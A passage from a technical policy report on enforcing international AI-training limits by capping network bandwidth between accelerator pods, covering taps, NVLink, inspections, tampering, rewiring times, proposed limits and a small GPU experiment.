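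Cankaya finds that both of the smaller splits would work on links between pods, which normally use single-mode fibre. Many shorter links use multimode fibre, a cheaper system with less signal to spare. Multimode links could take only the 5% split, and only if the fibres ran directly between devices without patch panels. Even on suitable links, Cankaya expects a loss of 0.5 dB to cause more failures, because measurements from Meta's data centres show that some links already receive much weaker signals than others.

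The diverted light also has to be strong enough to read. At 400 Gbps, a 10% split provides just about enough light for the best receivers. The lanes in a 1.6 Tbps link run about twice as fast and need a stronger signal, so inspectors would probably have to amplify it, but no suitable amplifier exists for multimode fibre. Replacing the optical equipment would cost about 1% of the data centre's total cost, while choosing the right type during construction would cost about 0.1%.

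Fast links also divide their data among several lanes. One type of 400 Gbps link has eight lanes of 50 Gbps in each direction and uses 16 fibres. A tap on one fibre would collect only fragments of each message, so the installer has to split every fibre and the equipment behind the tap has to reassemble the messages.

An inline limiter avoids most of these difficulties because it ends the original link and starts a new one. One transceiver, the module that converts light into electrical signals, receives all the lanes and reassembles the data, and a second sends the permitted traffic onwards at full strength. Cankaya assumes each 400 Gbps transceiver costs $450, which is a small expense on one uplink but a large one if the operator has to fit a pair to every fast link at a site.

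Work on fitting taps securely in practice is lagging behind the laboratory work. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a progress report by Amodo that rates two necessary tasks as "not on track": making sure that installers have placed the taps correctly, and physical security. Limiters would need both as well.

### Limiting NVLink

The links inside a server or rack need separate treatment. In an eight-GPU H100 server, the NVLink switches are chips on the same circuit board as the accelerators, so there is no cable to remove and an external limiter can't reach the traffic.

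NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks spread the same arrangement over a larger space. Each rack has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each and nine separate trays for the NVLink switches, all joined by copper connections at the back. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes the latest compute trays as cableless, so technicians would have no internal cables to unplug or fit with a limiter there either.

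NVLink's copper cables stay inside the rack, which makes the rack a natural boundary for a pod. Inspectors can therefore check the rack's network ports without touching NVLink. As racks grow, more of the traffic from running a model stays inside them, so a bandwidth limit at the rack's edge becomes less disruptive.

Governments might want to divide a rack if they considered 72 accelerators too many. NVIDIA's management software can already split an NVLink group into partitions that cannot communicate over NVLink, a feature meant for sharing machines between customers. This would be the cheapest way to make smaller pods, but the operator normally controls the software and could undo the partitions. Removing all the switch trays would be harder to reverse secretly, but it would cut every accelerator off from NVLink and make the rack far less useful for large models.

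Hardware that could monitor or restrict NVLink would take longer. A copper link at current speeds can lose 45 dB, which leaves about one part in 30,000 of the original signal. A simple splitter cannot produce a readable copy of that. Cankaya considers two alternatives for monitoring:

- NVIDIA could redesign its switch chips to copy some of the traffic to an inspector. This would not delay the original data, but only NVIDIA could make the change.
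- Installers could add retimers, chips that read a weakened signal and send on a clean version. Retimers for the latest link speeds are only now entering production, and their makers would have to add a way to extract the data. Each one would also add at least 60 nanoseconds of delay.

Cankaya expects either method to be costly and to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing. Both are designed to observe traffic, so limiting it too would require further development. NVIDIA slowed NVLink on the A800 and H800 before delivery, not on chips already in use. Amodo's limiter worked on network connections, and Cankaya still listed copper links as an open problem in April 2026. A limit that depends on slowing or dividing NVLink is therefore much less ready than one at the edge of the rack.

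AMD's Helios rack has fast internal links and separate network cards for traffic between racks, according to AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026). A limiter at the edge of the rack could therefore work in much the same way. Google's TPU pods are harder to limit because they can join more than 9,000 accelerators before they need the slower network outside. Cankaya warns that a company could complete a very large training run inside a single pod. A useful limit would have to divide the pod along its internal optical links, which carry data in both directions on one fibre and have little signal to spare for taps.

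### Counting the links at a Vera Rubin site

A Vera Rubin compute tray has four 1.6 Tbps paths to other racks and one 800 Gbps path to storage and users, which together can carry 7.2 Tbps in each direction. The DPU also has a much slower 1 Gbps management port, which is easy to overlook.

A rack contains 18 of these trays. A site with 100,000 accelerators would need 1,389 racks, and the table counts the last one as full although it would be only partly full.

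| Path out of the tray | Tray | Rack | Site |
|---|---|---|---|
| To other racks, 1.6 Tbps each | 4 | 72 | 100,008 |
| To storage and users, 800 Gbps each | 1 | 18 | 25,002 |
| DPU management, 1 Gbps each | 1 | 18 | 25,002 |
| All paths | 6 | 108 | 150,012 |
| Total speed, each way | 7.2 Tbps | 130 Tbps | 180,000 Tbps |

These are minimum figures. A 1.6 Tbps path may leave the tray through two 800 Gbps ports, which would double the number of cables on that row. The rack's switches and power equipment also have management connections.

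Putting a limiter on every path would be wasteful. If a rack may send 1 Mbps in total but each of its 90 fast paths has its own 1 Mbps limit, the rack could send 90 Mbps. To keep the total at 1 Mbps, the operator would have to limit each path to about 11 kbps or coordinate all 90 limiters. At $10,000 each, devices on the 100,008 paths between racks would also cost about $1 billion, and that price is for equipment that handles slower links. Amodo chose 400 Gbps for its tests because suitable hardware for 1.6 Tbps was scarce.

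A cheaper option would be for technicians to unplug the paths between racks and connect each rack's 18 DPU links to a small switch, with a limiter on the switch's only uplink. The site would need 1,389 limiters, one per rack, or 2,778 if each side supplied its own. At $10,000 each, they would cost about $14 million or $28 million.

Unplugging the cables would still take substantial labour. If a technician took five minutes to remove, label and seal each one, 100,008 cables would take about 8,300 hours. Fifty people could finish in about four working weeks, or eight if every path used two cables. Five minutes per cable is a rough estimate, but labour alone would probably not delay the work for years.

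The management ports would have to go through the limiter too. The 18 in each rack can together carry 18 Gbps, which is 18 times the limit that Lucid Computing recommends for a whole rack. An operator can't just join them to the user network, because the security of a DPU depends on keeping its controls isolated from the server. The small switch would therefore have to keep management and user traffic separate while the limiter counted both.

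## Rewiring, undeclared links and tampering

A limiter controls only the traffic that passes through it, so a single overlooked cable would let two pods exchange data at full speed. The verifier has to know that every link out of a pod is on a declared list, that nobody has altered the equipment, and that the cables are still where inspectors last saw them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose that the prover attest that the monitoring covers every link between servers and reports genuine figures, but a rival government would want physical evidence for both claims.

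### Listing every link

Inspectors can compile the list port by port. Each port on a pod's equipment has to be empty and sealed, lead to another port in the same pod, or lead to the limiter. Inspectors therefore don't have to trace the whole network, which can be very large. The research firm SemiAnalysis explains in *100000 H100 Clusters* that one or two layers of switches can connect every H100 in a small cluster at 400 Gbps, while large clusters need more layers. A network that keeps full speed throughout has roughly as many links in each layer as accelerators. With three layers, a site with 100,000 H100s would have about 300,000 links, but only about 100,000 of them would cross a pod's boundary.

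Network cables are only part of the list:

| Link or component | What inspectors have to confirm |
|---|---|
| Fast links inside the pod | Both ends are in the same pod |
| Cables to other racks | They are gone, or they lead to the limiter |
| Storage and user network | All its traffic goes through the limiter |
| Management ports on servers, DPUs, switches and power equipment | The limiter counts this traffic too |
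| Wireless parts | There are none |
| Local drives | Their number and capacity match the declaration, and they stay in the pod |
| Power cables and coolant pipes | They carry no significant data signal |

Drives are on the list partly because extra storage would let a pod hold more of a large model's training state. Lucid Computing recommends that the agreement cap each pod's storage and that inspectors check it. In its design, inspectors would also control which pods connect to which request router and periodically change these assignments.

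The last row matters less for a bandwidth limit than for other kinds of verification. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how to stop data from bypassing network taps, including by radio, sound and electrical signals. It concludes that a verifier can tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second. At 5 kbps, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. That leak would add only 0.5% to a 1 Mbps limit, so inspectors can concentrate on ordinary cables and wireless parts.

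### Opening the servers

Some of these parts are inside the servers. Lucid Computing proposes that inspectors open every GPU machine at least once, at the start, to look for undeclared network components, especially wireless ones. The inspection should reveal an extra network card or drive, but not a change made after the inspectors leave.

Inspecting every server would be slow but manageable. A site with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 servers. If a pair of inspectors spent an hour on each, which is a guess, they would need 25,000 person-hours in total, or about three months for 50 people. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider frequent full inspections infeasible because there are millions of AI chips. They would inspect everything once and then check only small portions at random, after maintenance or when the verifier demands it. If 1% of the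 servers at this site needed repairs each month, inspectors would have to recheck about four a day.

An inspector may not recognise a component that someone has modified to look normal. To help detect tampering, inspectors can X-ray a part and compare it with a known good example, as companies already do to find counterfeit electronics. Taking equipment apart in a laboratory is more thorough, but MIRI estimates that each sample of ten racks would involve disassembling or destroying tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Even then, MIRI is unsure whether the inspectors or the people hiding the components would have the advantage.

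### Watching the site between visits

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring who enters a data centre, which devices they touch, the site's outer perimeter and the cabling of the verifier's own equipment. Cameras could do much of this. They would show a technician plugging in a cable if they had a clear view of the ports and the operator couldn't interfere with the recording.

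Seals show that somebody has opened a door or uncovered a port. One simple type contains reflective particles in a random pattern, which an inspector compares with an earlier photograph. Harack and colleagues suggest using adhesive glitter in a similar way to identify individual chips. But a seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it, and a capable government might find a way to replace it. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will soon be reliable against such an adversary, and expects sites to need cameras, sensors or guards as well.

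An enclosure makes it harder to add a link and easier to notice an attempt. MIRI's example design encloses eight Blackwell racks in sheet metal, with more metal between the racks. Filters on the power cables block stray signals, radio jammers drown them out, and sensors monitor for unexpected signals. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. For a site with 1,389 racks, that comes to $6 million to $26 million, excluding guards and inspections.

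MIRI based these figures on three weeks of research and had not built a prototype. It had particular trouble estimating the price of power filters, because manufacturers make them in small numbers and largely by hand. A bandwidth limit may not need the full design, since it can tolerate more leakage than the taps MIRI had in mind. If time were short, MIRI would first address power lines and radio signals from standard components.

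### What random visits can catch

Inspectors can check a random sample of pods on each visit instead of every pod. If a fraction p of the pods have an illegal link and inspectors check n pods, their chance of finding at least one illegal link is 1 − (1 − p)^n, assuming they always recognise one when they see it.

If an operator had secretly joined a tenth of the pods at a site with 780 pods of 128 H100s, inspectors who checked 30 pods would have a 96% chance of finding a joined one. If the operator had joined only 1% of them, the chance would fall to 26%, and inspectors would have to check about 300 pods to raise it to 95%. That 1% is eight pods, or about 1,000 chips, which together could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about four weeks at the speed Meta achieved. Smaller pods make the problem worse, because joining just five pods of 16 H100s, fewer than one in a thousand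 of the site's pods, would cut the time to reach the ceiling from five years to one.

Random visits are therefore likely to catch a large secret cluster but unlikely to catch a small one, so detecting small clusters depends more on cameras and seals. A modest chance of discovery may still deter a government. Cankaya assumes that a cheater wants to stay in the agreement and avoid being caught. Such a government has to weigh the benefit of an illegal training run against the chance and consequences of being caught, and it has to evade every safeguard every time.

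Inspectors will also find problems with innocent causes, such as a seal that a technician broke by accident or a camera that failed. Treating every fault as cheating could collapse the agreement, but the verifier can't accept every excuse without making the safeguards useless. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common, and agreeing on increasingly intrusive checks to settle each case. An unexplained cable between two pods would be easier to judge than most anomalies, because there are few innocent explanations for it if the rules forbid such cables.

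### Two limiters, one from each side

Unlike a cable, a hidden function in a limiter's chip isn't visible to inspectors. According to a survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues, no single technique for checking chips during design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Cankaya also says that researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

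With two limiters in series, the two sides don't need a device they both trust. The limiters should record nearly the same number of bytes, so inspectors could infer from a lasting difference that one had failed or that someone had altered it. The arrangement works only if the devices don't share a weakness, and Cankaya advises using different suppliers and as little common code as possible for equipment of this kind. Neither device can limit traffic on a cable that bypasses both.

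No one has shown that the whole set of safeguards works in a large data centre. Lucid Computing leaves a complete analysis of physical security for later. Cankaya and colleagues assume that physical monitoring will force all traffic through their device, and they list the secure installation of network taps, and even their power supply, as unsolved problems. The AI Alignment Forum essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* is more optimistic, and concludes that governments with a year to prepare could securely remove the links between racks or limit them to 100 KB/s (800 kbps). But the essay is based on about a week of research and tested neither measure, so it is weak evidence that either would work against a government determined to cheat.

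### How quickly an operator could restore the links

A government might also leave the agreement openly. Its accelerators would still have their full capability, so it would only have to restore the network. There appear to be no published timings for this, so the estimates below are for a hypothetical site with 100,000 accelerators and 50 technicians working eight hours a day. They allow five minutes for each cable, the same as for removing it, and half an hour for each limiter.

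| What the operator has to undo | Estimated time | When inspectors would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Switch settings, if the operator has the passwords | Less than an hour | Within minutes if the verifier has its own traffic counter, otherwise at the next report or visit |
| Sealed limiters, one per rack | Two days | Within minutes, when the first device stops reporting |
| One in seven of the removed cables | Three days | The same day with cameras, otherwise at the next visit |
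| All removed cables, if they are still on site | Four weeks | The same day with cameras, otherwise at the next visit |
| Cables and transceivers stored elsewhere | Weeks to months, depending on spare stocks | When the operator collects or replaces them |

Restoring one cable in seven may be enough, since Meta's Llama 3 cluster had a similar reduction in bandwidth between its largest groups of GPUs. A government could also shorten the work by sending more staff, and 500 technicians could reconnect every cable in about two days. Testing the links and finding the faulty ones could then add days or weeks.

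If technicians had also unplugged the cables between racks, removing the sealed limiters alone would not restore the cluster. Each rack would regain only the speed of the one link where its limiter had been installed.

If the cameras were working, inspectors would probably notice any of these changes except a change of settings before the operator had finished. Other governments would then need time to respond. Once reconnected, 100,000 H100s running at Meta's speed could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. A run as large as Llama 3's would take 11 days, and one of 10^27 FLOP more than nine months. Under an agreement with a low ceiling on training compute, nearly all the warning would therefore have to come while the operator was still rebuilding the network.

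Governments could make rewiring take longer by storing the removed transceivers away from the site under joint guard. About 100,000 links of 400 Gbps need 200,000 transceivers, which would cost $90 million at Cankaya's assumed price of $450 each. That is about 2% of the price of the accelerators, so a government could afford a second set. Inspectors would therefore have to keep track of spare transceivers too.

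### What the operator has to fear

The prover has to let a rival's equipment handle its traffic and a rival's inspectors enter its buildings. Harack and colleagues think the inspectors themselves pose little risk. In a data centre they would mainly see the building's layout, the hardware and its connections, which are what they came to check. The United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to much more sensitive sites under the 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. Harack and colleagues still advise governments to keep military equipment away from AI data centres, so that inspectors don't come across it.

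A rival's limiter could be a greater danger if it copied the traffic and sent it out. The operator can encrypt the traffic and also check everything the verifier's device transmits. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator an identical copy of each message, and the operator confirms that it contains only what the two sides agreed. A limiter might need to send only a byte count once a minute, which the operator could compare with its own count.

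A malicious device might still hide information in the exact timing or shape of its light signals. Cankaya would pass the messages through the prover's own converter, which would turn the light into an electrical signal and back, then send it on at a different moment. A second splitter would let the verifier check that the prover had not changed the contents. Deliberate faults could also reveal information, at one bit per fault, so the two sides would agree on how many faults to allow before they investigate.

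Limiters can also break down without any tampering. If each one failed once in ten years on average, a site with one on each of its 1,389 racks would have a failure every two or three days. Each failure would affect only one rack, but without a standby limiter, waiting for a foreign inspector to approve every replacement would soon become expensive. The site would need inspectors who could come quickly, or the operator would need permission to replace a device on camera.

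The operator also faces a risk: if its rival, the verifier, could send commands to every limiter, it could shut down the site by cutting off every pod at once, perhaps during a political crisis. One defence is to build limiters that cannot receive commands. Cankaya recommends simple, non-programmable circuits for network taps, and one-way optical links where data must flow in only one direction. A limiter could use both. The verifier would then receive the byte counts but have no remote control, and people from both sides would have to visit the device to change the limit.

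The agreement could also allow a manual bypass behind a seal. In an emergency, the operator would break the seal and reconnect the pod, and the limiter would report that traffic had stopped passing through it. Inspectors would then have to decide whether the emergency was real, and the operator would have full use of the link until they arrived.

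## Setting the bandwidth figure

The parties also have to agree on how many bytes per second may cross a pod's boundary. A limit well above what inference needs can still be far too low for ordinary training, but choosing one becomes much harder once negotiators account for training methods that send less data.

### The gap between training and inference

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the gap for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, its gradient takes up

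671 × 10^9 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 TB.

In ordinary data parallelism, every pod sends about 1.34 TB and receives the same amount at each training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the pod needs about 134 GB/s in each direction.

For inference they assume a pod of 72 accelerators, each processing 10,000 tokens per second, which is near the top of the range that SemiAnalysis has measured. At 2 bytes per token, the pod needs

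72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s.

Training therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much bandwidth. Both inputs are rough, but an error of two or three times in either would hardly matter with a gap that large.

Scher and Thiergart found an even larger gap in 2024, with training needing about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Their training figure for the largest Llama 3 model was almost the same, at 131 GB/s each way, but they expected a pod of 128 H100s to need only 85 KB/s for inference. They scaled Meta's measurement of about 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 GPUs up to 128 GPUs, and allowed 17 bits per token, enough to give each of the 128,000 entries in the model's vocabulary its own number.

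That is about 310 tokens per second for each GPU, compared with 10,000 in the newer estimate. Part of the difference comes from the models, since Llama 3 uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token and DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion. Newer chips and software account for some of the rest. Inference traffic grows with the number of tokens a pod can process, so a limit that left ample bandwidth for inference in 2024 could slow inference on a pod of newer chips.

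The gap is also smaller for pipeline parallelism. In Llama 3, each token passes between layers as 16,384 numbers of 2 bytes each, or about 33 KB, and the same amount of data returns in the backward pass. The total is about 30,000 times the size of the token itself. That gap is still large, but it is about one-fiftieth of Scher and Thiergart's figure for data parallelism.

### Allowing for training that sends less

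Scher and Thiergart assume that an operator trying to evade the limit could exchange updates a hundredth as often and compress each one a hundredfold. The pod would then need 13.1 MB/s, instead of the 131 GB/s needed for ordinary data parallelism. To make the run take about 100 times as long, they divide by another 100 and get 131 KB/s, which they round down to 125 KB/s, or 1 Mbps.

The limit is now only about one and a half times the 85 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart think inference needs, so most of the gap between the two has gone. They call the figure illustrative and warn that simply multiplying the two savings is imprecise.

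For DeepSeek-R1, the same steps give no single limit that would both slow training a hundredfold and leave enough bandwidth for inference. Training would need 13.4 MB/s after both savings, so a hundredfold slowdown would require a limit of 134 KB/s, but a busy pod of 72 accelerators needs 1.4 MB/s for inference. A limit just high enough for inference would slow training by a factor of only about nine.

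Negotiators could respond by compressing the permitted traffic, accepting slower inference or settling for a smaller slowdown in training. They could also aim the limit at models too large for one rack, which would have to send data between racks throughout every training step. DeepSeek-R1's training state is 5 to 11 TB, which fits in the 13.5 TB of fast memory in a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators, so each rack could train its own copy between exchanges with other racks.

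### Three limits proposed in 2026

Proposals published in 2026 range from 100 KB/s to 125 MB/s. The table converts them to the same units and includes Scher and Thiergart's earlier example.

| Limit per pod, each way | In bits | Pod | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s | 0.8 Mbps | A rack of about 100 H100-equivalents | Google's average traffic |
| 125 KB/s (Scher and Thiergart) | 1 Mbps | 128 H100s | Estimated training and inference traffic for Llama 3 |
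| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 8 Mbps | A server with two A100s | Small experiments |
| 125 MB/s (Lucid Computing) | 1,000 Mbps | A rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators | The heaviest permitted use, with a margin |

The 100 KB/s figure comes from dividing Google's traffic among its chips. Google reported processing 480 trillion tokens a month and had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, enough for 30,000 racks of 100. Each rack would handle 16 billion tokens a month, or about 6,000 per second. At 4 bytes per token, that is 25 KB/s. (The original estimate gives 12 billion tokens per rack "every second", but this must mean every month, since the data rate it gives is 20 KB/s.) A limit of 100 KB/s would allow about four times the average.

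However, the token count is older than the chip count. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) dates the 480 trillion figure to May 2025. By late 2025 the total had reached 1.3 quadrillion a month, according to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, which would require 67 KB/s for the average rack. In May 2026 Google reported more than 3.2 quadrillion, which would require 165 KB/s on the same 30,000 racks. Google has presumably added chips, but it would need about 4.9 million H100-equivalents to bring the average down to 100 KB/s.

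The Decoder argues that Google's total mostly reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of real use. The total overstates the traffic if it includes tokens that models generate while working out an answer but never send to the user. But the average also covers chips that were training models or standing idle, so a rack that only serves users will be much busier than the average, especially at peak times.

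Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose 1 MB/s by running training and inference on two small servers and looking for a level between the traffic each workload produced. They acknowledge that they picked this threshold partly by eye, from graphs. They recommend starting negotiations at 1 to 10 Mbps, with a higher limit for operators who can show an unusual need.

Their limit of 1 MB/s per server is hard to apply to a rack. Each server had two GPUs, so the limit allowed 500 KB/s per GPU. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would get 36 MB/s. If the whole rack had to share 1 MB/s, it would get less than the 1.4 MB/s that they estimate a busy pod of that size needs. An agreement therefore has to state whether the limit applies per chip or per pod.

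Lucid Computing started from the most traffic a rack could legitimately generate. In its example, the rack runs a mixture-of-experts model with 6 trillion parameters, 400 billion of which are active for each token. Reading a token takes two operations per active parameter, or 8 × 10^11 operations. If the rack performs 3.6 × 10^17 useful operations per second, it can read at most 450,000 tokens per second. Lucid Computing estimates that the rack writes more slowly, at about 100,000 tokens per second, because the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory for every round of new tokens.

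These maximum speeds explain most of the difference between 100 KB/s and 125 MB/s:

| Inbound traffic | Rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Average text traffic in the 100 KB/s proposal | 20 KB/s | |
| Text for a rack reading at full speed | 1.8 MB/s | 90 times |
| The same text with encryption, formatting and retries | 5.4 MB/s | 3 times |
| Requests consisting mostly of images | 60 MB/s | 11 times |
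| Lucid Computing's safety margin | 125 MB/s | 2 times |

Lucid Computing used Anthropic's Claude to produce this analysis, so negotiators would want to check the inputs, although the arithmetic is easy to repeat. The company's reasoning is the most useful of the three because it starts from what the hardware can do. A pod can't use more input than it can read, so the verifier has a reason to reject any limit above that rate. Lucid Computing advises against rounding up to a standard network speed because a limit of 10 Gbps would make its estimated slowdown ten times smaller.

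But its outbound limit looks too generous. It expects answers to take up 1 to 2 MB/s, or about 10 MB/s if the pod returns embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), yet it allows 125 MB/s in both directions. Scher and Thiergart suggest separate limits for each direction. An outbound limit of 20 MB/s would still be twice the expected maximum, and it would make each exchange of gradients take about six times as long, because pods have to send gradients as well as receive them.

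### Permitted work that strains a limit

Image generation would be the workload most likely to exceed a low outbound limit. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiments, a server with two GPUs generated one image every two seconds, and its traffic peaked at about 700 KB/s. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, a rack of 72 would reach about 25 MB/s. Newer GPUs would generate images faster and so produce more traffic. Video generation produced less traffic because each clip took much longer to compute.

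None of the three proposals gives a separate figure for video sent into a pod. A high-definition stream uses about 5 Mbps, or 0.6 MB/s. A limit of 1 MB/s would allow one such stream for an entire rack, while 125 MB/s would allow 200. Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen would also add a steady flow of images into the pod.

Long conversations need more bandwidth because a pod may not have the earlier part in memory. With Lucid Computing's random routing, every request has to include the whole conversation. A conversation of 100,000 tokens is about 400 KB of text, which would take four seconds to arrive at 100 KB/s. At 125 MB/s it would arrive almost instantly, and the pod's computing speed would become the constraint, since the pod could process only four or five such conversations per second.

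Agents that use tools make this worse, because each tool result arrives in a new request that repeats everything that came before. If an agent makes 50 such requests while its conversation grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, the pods would receive about 2.5 million tokens, or 10 MB of text, instead of 400 KB. They would also have to process the repeated text each time, and the extra computation would probably cost the operator more than the bandwidth.

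An operator can greatly reduce text traffic by sending token IDs instead of text. At 17 bits per token, a rack reading 450,000 tokens per second needs about 960 KB/s, which just fits within a 1 MB/s limit before encryption. Scher and Thiergart think compression could bring this below one bit per token. That seems optimistic for new text, which usually carries a few bits of information per token, but even 4 bits per token would reduce the traffic to 225 KB/s.

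Output format also affects how much bandwidth a pod needs. The streaming format that Cankaya describes uses about 250 bytes per token, so 100,000 tokens per second would use 25 MB/s. The operator could send only the tokens out of the pod and have a computer on the other side add the formatting. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to change software built around ordinary web formats.

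Compression can't do much for a model that spans several pods. If an operator split a model as wide as Llama 3 between two racks, about 33 KB would have to cross between them for every token. A 125 MB/s limit would allow 3,800 tokens per second, a small fraction of the speed of a single rack, and a 1 MB/s limit would allow 30. Key-value caches would also be slow to move between pods, because they too contain far more data than the text they came from.

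Scher and Thiergart point out that governments could use small pods to restrict inference with very large models. Governments that want to restrict only training may have to allow larger pods as models grow.

Scientific computing may need more bandwidth than the limit allows. A weather simulation, for example, typically divides the atmosphere among many machines, which exchange values along their shared borders at every time step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test such programs. Data centres might have to run them in a separate area with fast links, where inspectors would need some other way to rule out AI training.

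### Loading a model

The largest legitimate transfer is the model itself, and the time to load it depends directly on the limit:

| Model | Size | At 100 KB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 125 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 670 GB | 78 days | 7.8 days | 1.5 hours |
| Llama 3 405B, 16-bit | 810 GB | 94 days | 9.4 days | 1.8 hours |
| 6 trillion parameters, 8-bit | 6 TB | 1.9 years | 69 days | 13 hours |

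A 13-hour load once a month would take up less than 2% of a pod's time. A 69-day load would make the pod nearly useless, because developers often release a new model sooner than that. Any limit near 1 MB/s therefore needs a special arrangement for loading.

Local storage would help after a restart, but the storage cap that Lucid Computing recommends could rule it out. Lucid's example pod has only 4 TB of fast storage, too little for the 6 TB model it is meant to serve. After a power failure, the pod would need 13 hours to reload the model through the uplink. The agreement could allow just enough storage for one copy of the approved model.

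Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally restores the pod's normal fast connection, such as once every 48 hours. At 400 Gbps, the 6 TB model would load in two minutes. But an operator could use the same opening to exchange training updates. Moving 6 TB every 48 hours averages 35 MB/s, so each two-minute opening would let through about 35 times as much data as a 1 MB/s limit allows in two days.

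Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading models through a server that the verifier trusts. This would close most of that loophole, because only approved models could enter at high speed. The server could recognise them by computing a short fingerprint of each file and comparing it with a list of approved fingerprints, since even a small change to the parameters would change the fingerprint. The operator would have to trust the server with its model, or the two sides would have to design a server that could not leak it.

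A simpler option is to allow fast traffic into the pod but not out of it. Loading a model requires only inbound traffic, whereas pods training together also have to send updates out. The equipment would have to enforce the direction physically or count traffic in each direction separately. The operator could still send in new versions of a model trained elsewhere, which could help with reinforcement learning.

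### Choosing the averaging window

Traffic comes in bursts, so the agreement also has to specify the period over which the limiter measures the average. If the 1 MB/s limit applied to every second, a 1.4 MB image would take more than a second to leave the pod, even if the link had been idle for the previous minute. With a one-minute window, the pod could send the image immediately and stay within the 60 MB allowed per minute.

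Lucid Computing recommends averaging bandwidth over 60 seconds, which at 125 MB/s allows 7.5 GB per minute. A one-hour window would allow 450 GB, which the operator could send in nine seconds over a 400 Gbps link. The long-run total is the same, so a longer window helps someone who is secretly training only if the chips would otherwise sit idle during a slow exchange. Chips that can keep computing while the data is sent gain little from sending it in one burst.

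A longer window helps the operator more, because demand varies over the day. A daily total of 86 GB averages 1 MB/s but lets the pod use more during busy hours and less at night. A longer window does not solve the loading problem, because one 6 TB load per month would add 2.3 MB/s to the average, and covering it would require more than tripling a 1 MB/s limit.

The limiter also has to use a sliding window. If it reset its count at the start of each hour, an operator could use one hour's allowance just before the reset and the next hour's just after it, sending twice the intended amount in a few seconds.

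Monitoring speed without a hard limit can miss data sent between readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's software read the traffic every 15 seconds and displayed five-minute averages. An operator who knew the schedule could send data between readings without triggering the high-speed alert. They added a second alert for more than 2 GB in an hour, an average of about 560 KB/s. Counting total bytes is more reliable than sampling the speed, and they consider a hard limit unaffected by the gaps between readings.

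### What a compliant operator gives up

Lucid Computing expects an operator not to notice its 125 MB/s limit. That is plausible for request and answer traffic, but the limit rules out several techniques that make inference cheaper. The operator could no longer share caches between pods or spread a very large model across several pods, and it would have to plan model updates hours ahead.

Random routing can also reduce performance, because it will sometimes send new requests to a pod that is already overloaded, while an ordinary router sends them to the least busy machines. Lucid Computing suggests that a pod could signal the router to skip it for about ten seconds. The number of pods skipped at once would need a cap, because an operator could otherwise use the feature to steer training traffic to particular pods. The company has not measured the effect on performance.

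At 1 MB/s, a rack that sent uncompressed text could read at only about 55% of its full speed, so the operator would have to compress its text. It could also offer little image or video work. At 100 KB/s, the same rack would read at less than 6% of full speed, and at less than half even with text compressed to 4 bits per token. Such a strict limit suits a pause in which governments are willing to lose a good deal of inference capacity, but a company would have little reason to accept it voluntarily.

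Setting different limits for different pods would hinder legitimate work less than a single limit would. A pod that only generates long text answers could have a very low outbound limit, while one that generates images could have a higher one. The verifier would have to restrict the number of pods with high limits, since an operator could claim that all its pods generate images. Pods with high limits could also train together more easily, so inspectors would have reason to watch them more closely.

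The parties would have to revise the figure as chips improve. If a new rack can read twice as many tokens per second, its operator will ask for twice the bandwidth. But a model of a given size will still have gradients of the same size, so doubling the limit would halve the time pods need to exchange them. Negotiators could avoid some of this loosening by requiring better compression before they agree to an increase, or by putting fewer of the new chips in each pod.

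## What happened when a limit was tested on GPUs

Most of the proposed bandwidth figures come from calculation, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran training and inference on real GPUs in July 2026. They published their code so others could repeat the work. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, supervised the project, so it was not fully independent. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it a starting point and are more confident in the overall conclusions than in the details.

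### The servers and the programs

The experiment used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs and 160 GB of GPU memory. Each server represented a pod. A single Ethernet link connected them at 100 Gbps (12.5 GB/s) in each direction, the lowest speed Amodo lists for links between racks in leading AI data centres.

The GPUs had no NVLink, so those in the same server exchanged data over PCIe, a server's ordinary internal connection, at about 32 GB/s each way, roughly a ninth of what NVLink gives an A100. Slow internal links lengthen each training step, so servers with faster links would probably have sent each other more training traffic per second.

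| Program | Details | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B | All four GPUs, 400 steps | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Training a small mixture-of-experts model | All four GPUs, 3.7 billion parameters | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Text from Llama 2 70B | One server, answers of up to 1,024 tokens | About 10 KB/s |
| Images from Stable Diffusion XL | 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, one every two seconds | Up to 700 KB/s |
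| Video from Wan2.2 | Clips of about five seconds | Less than for images |
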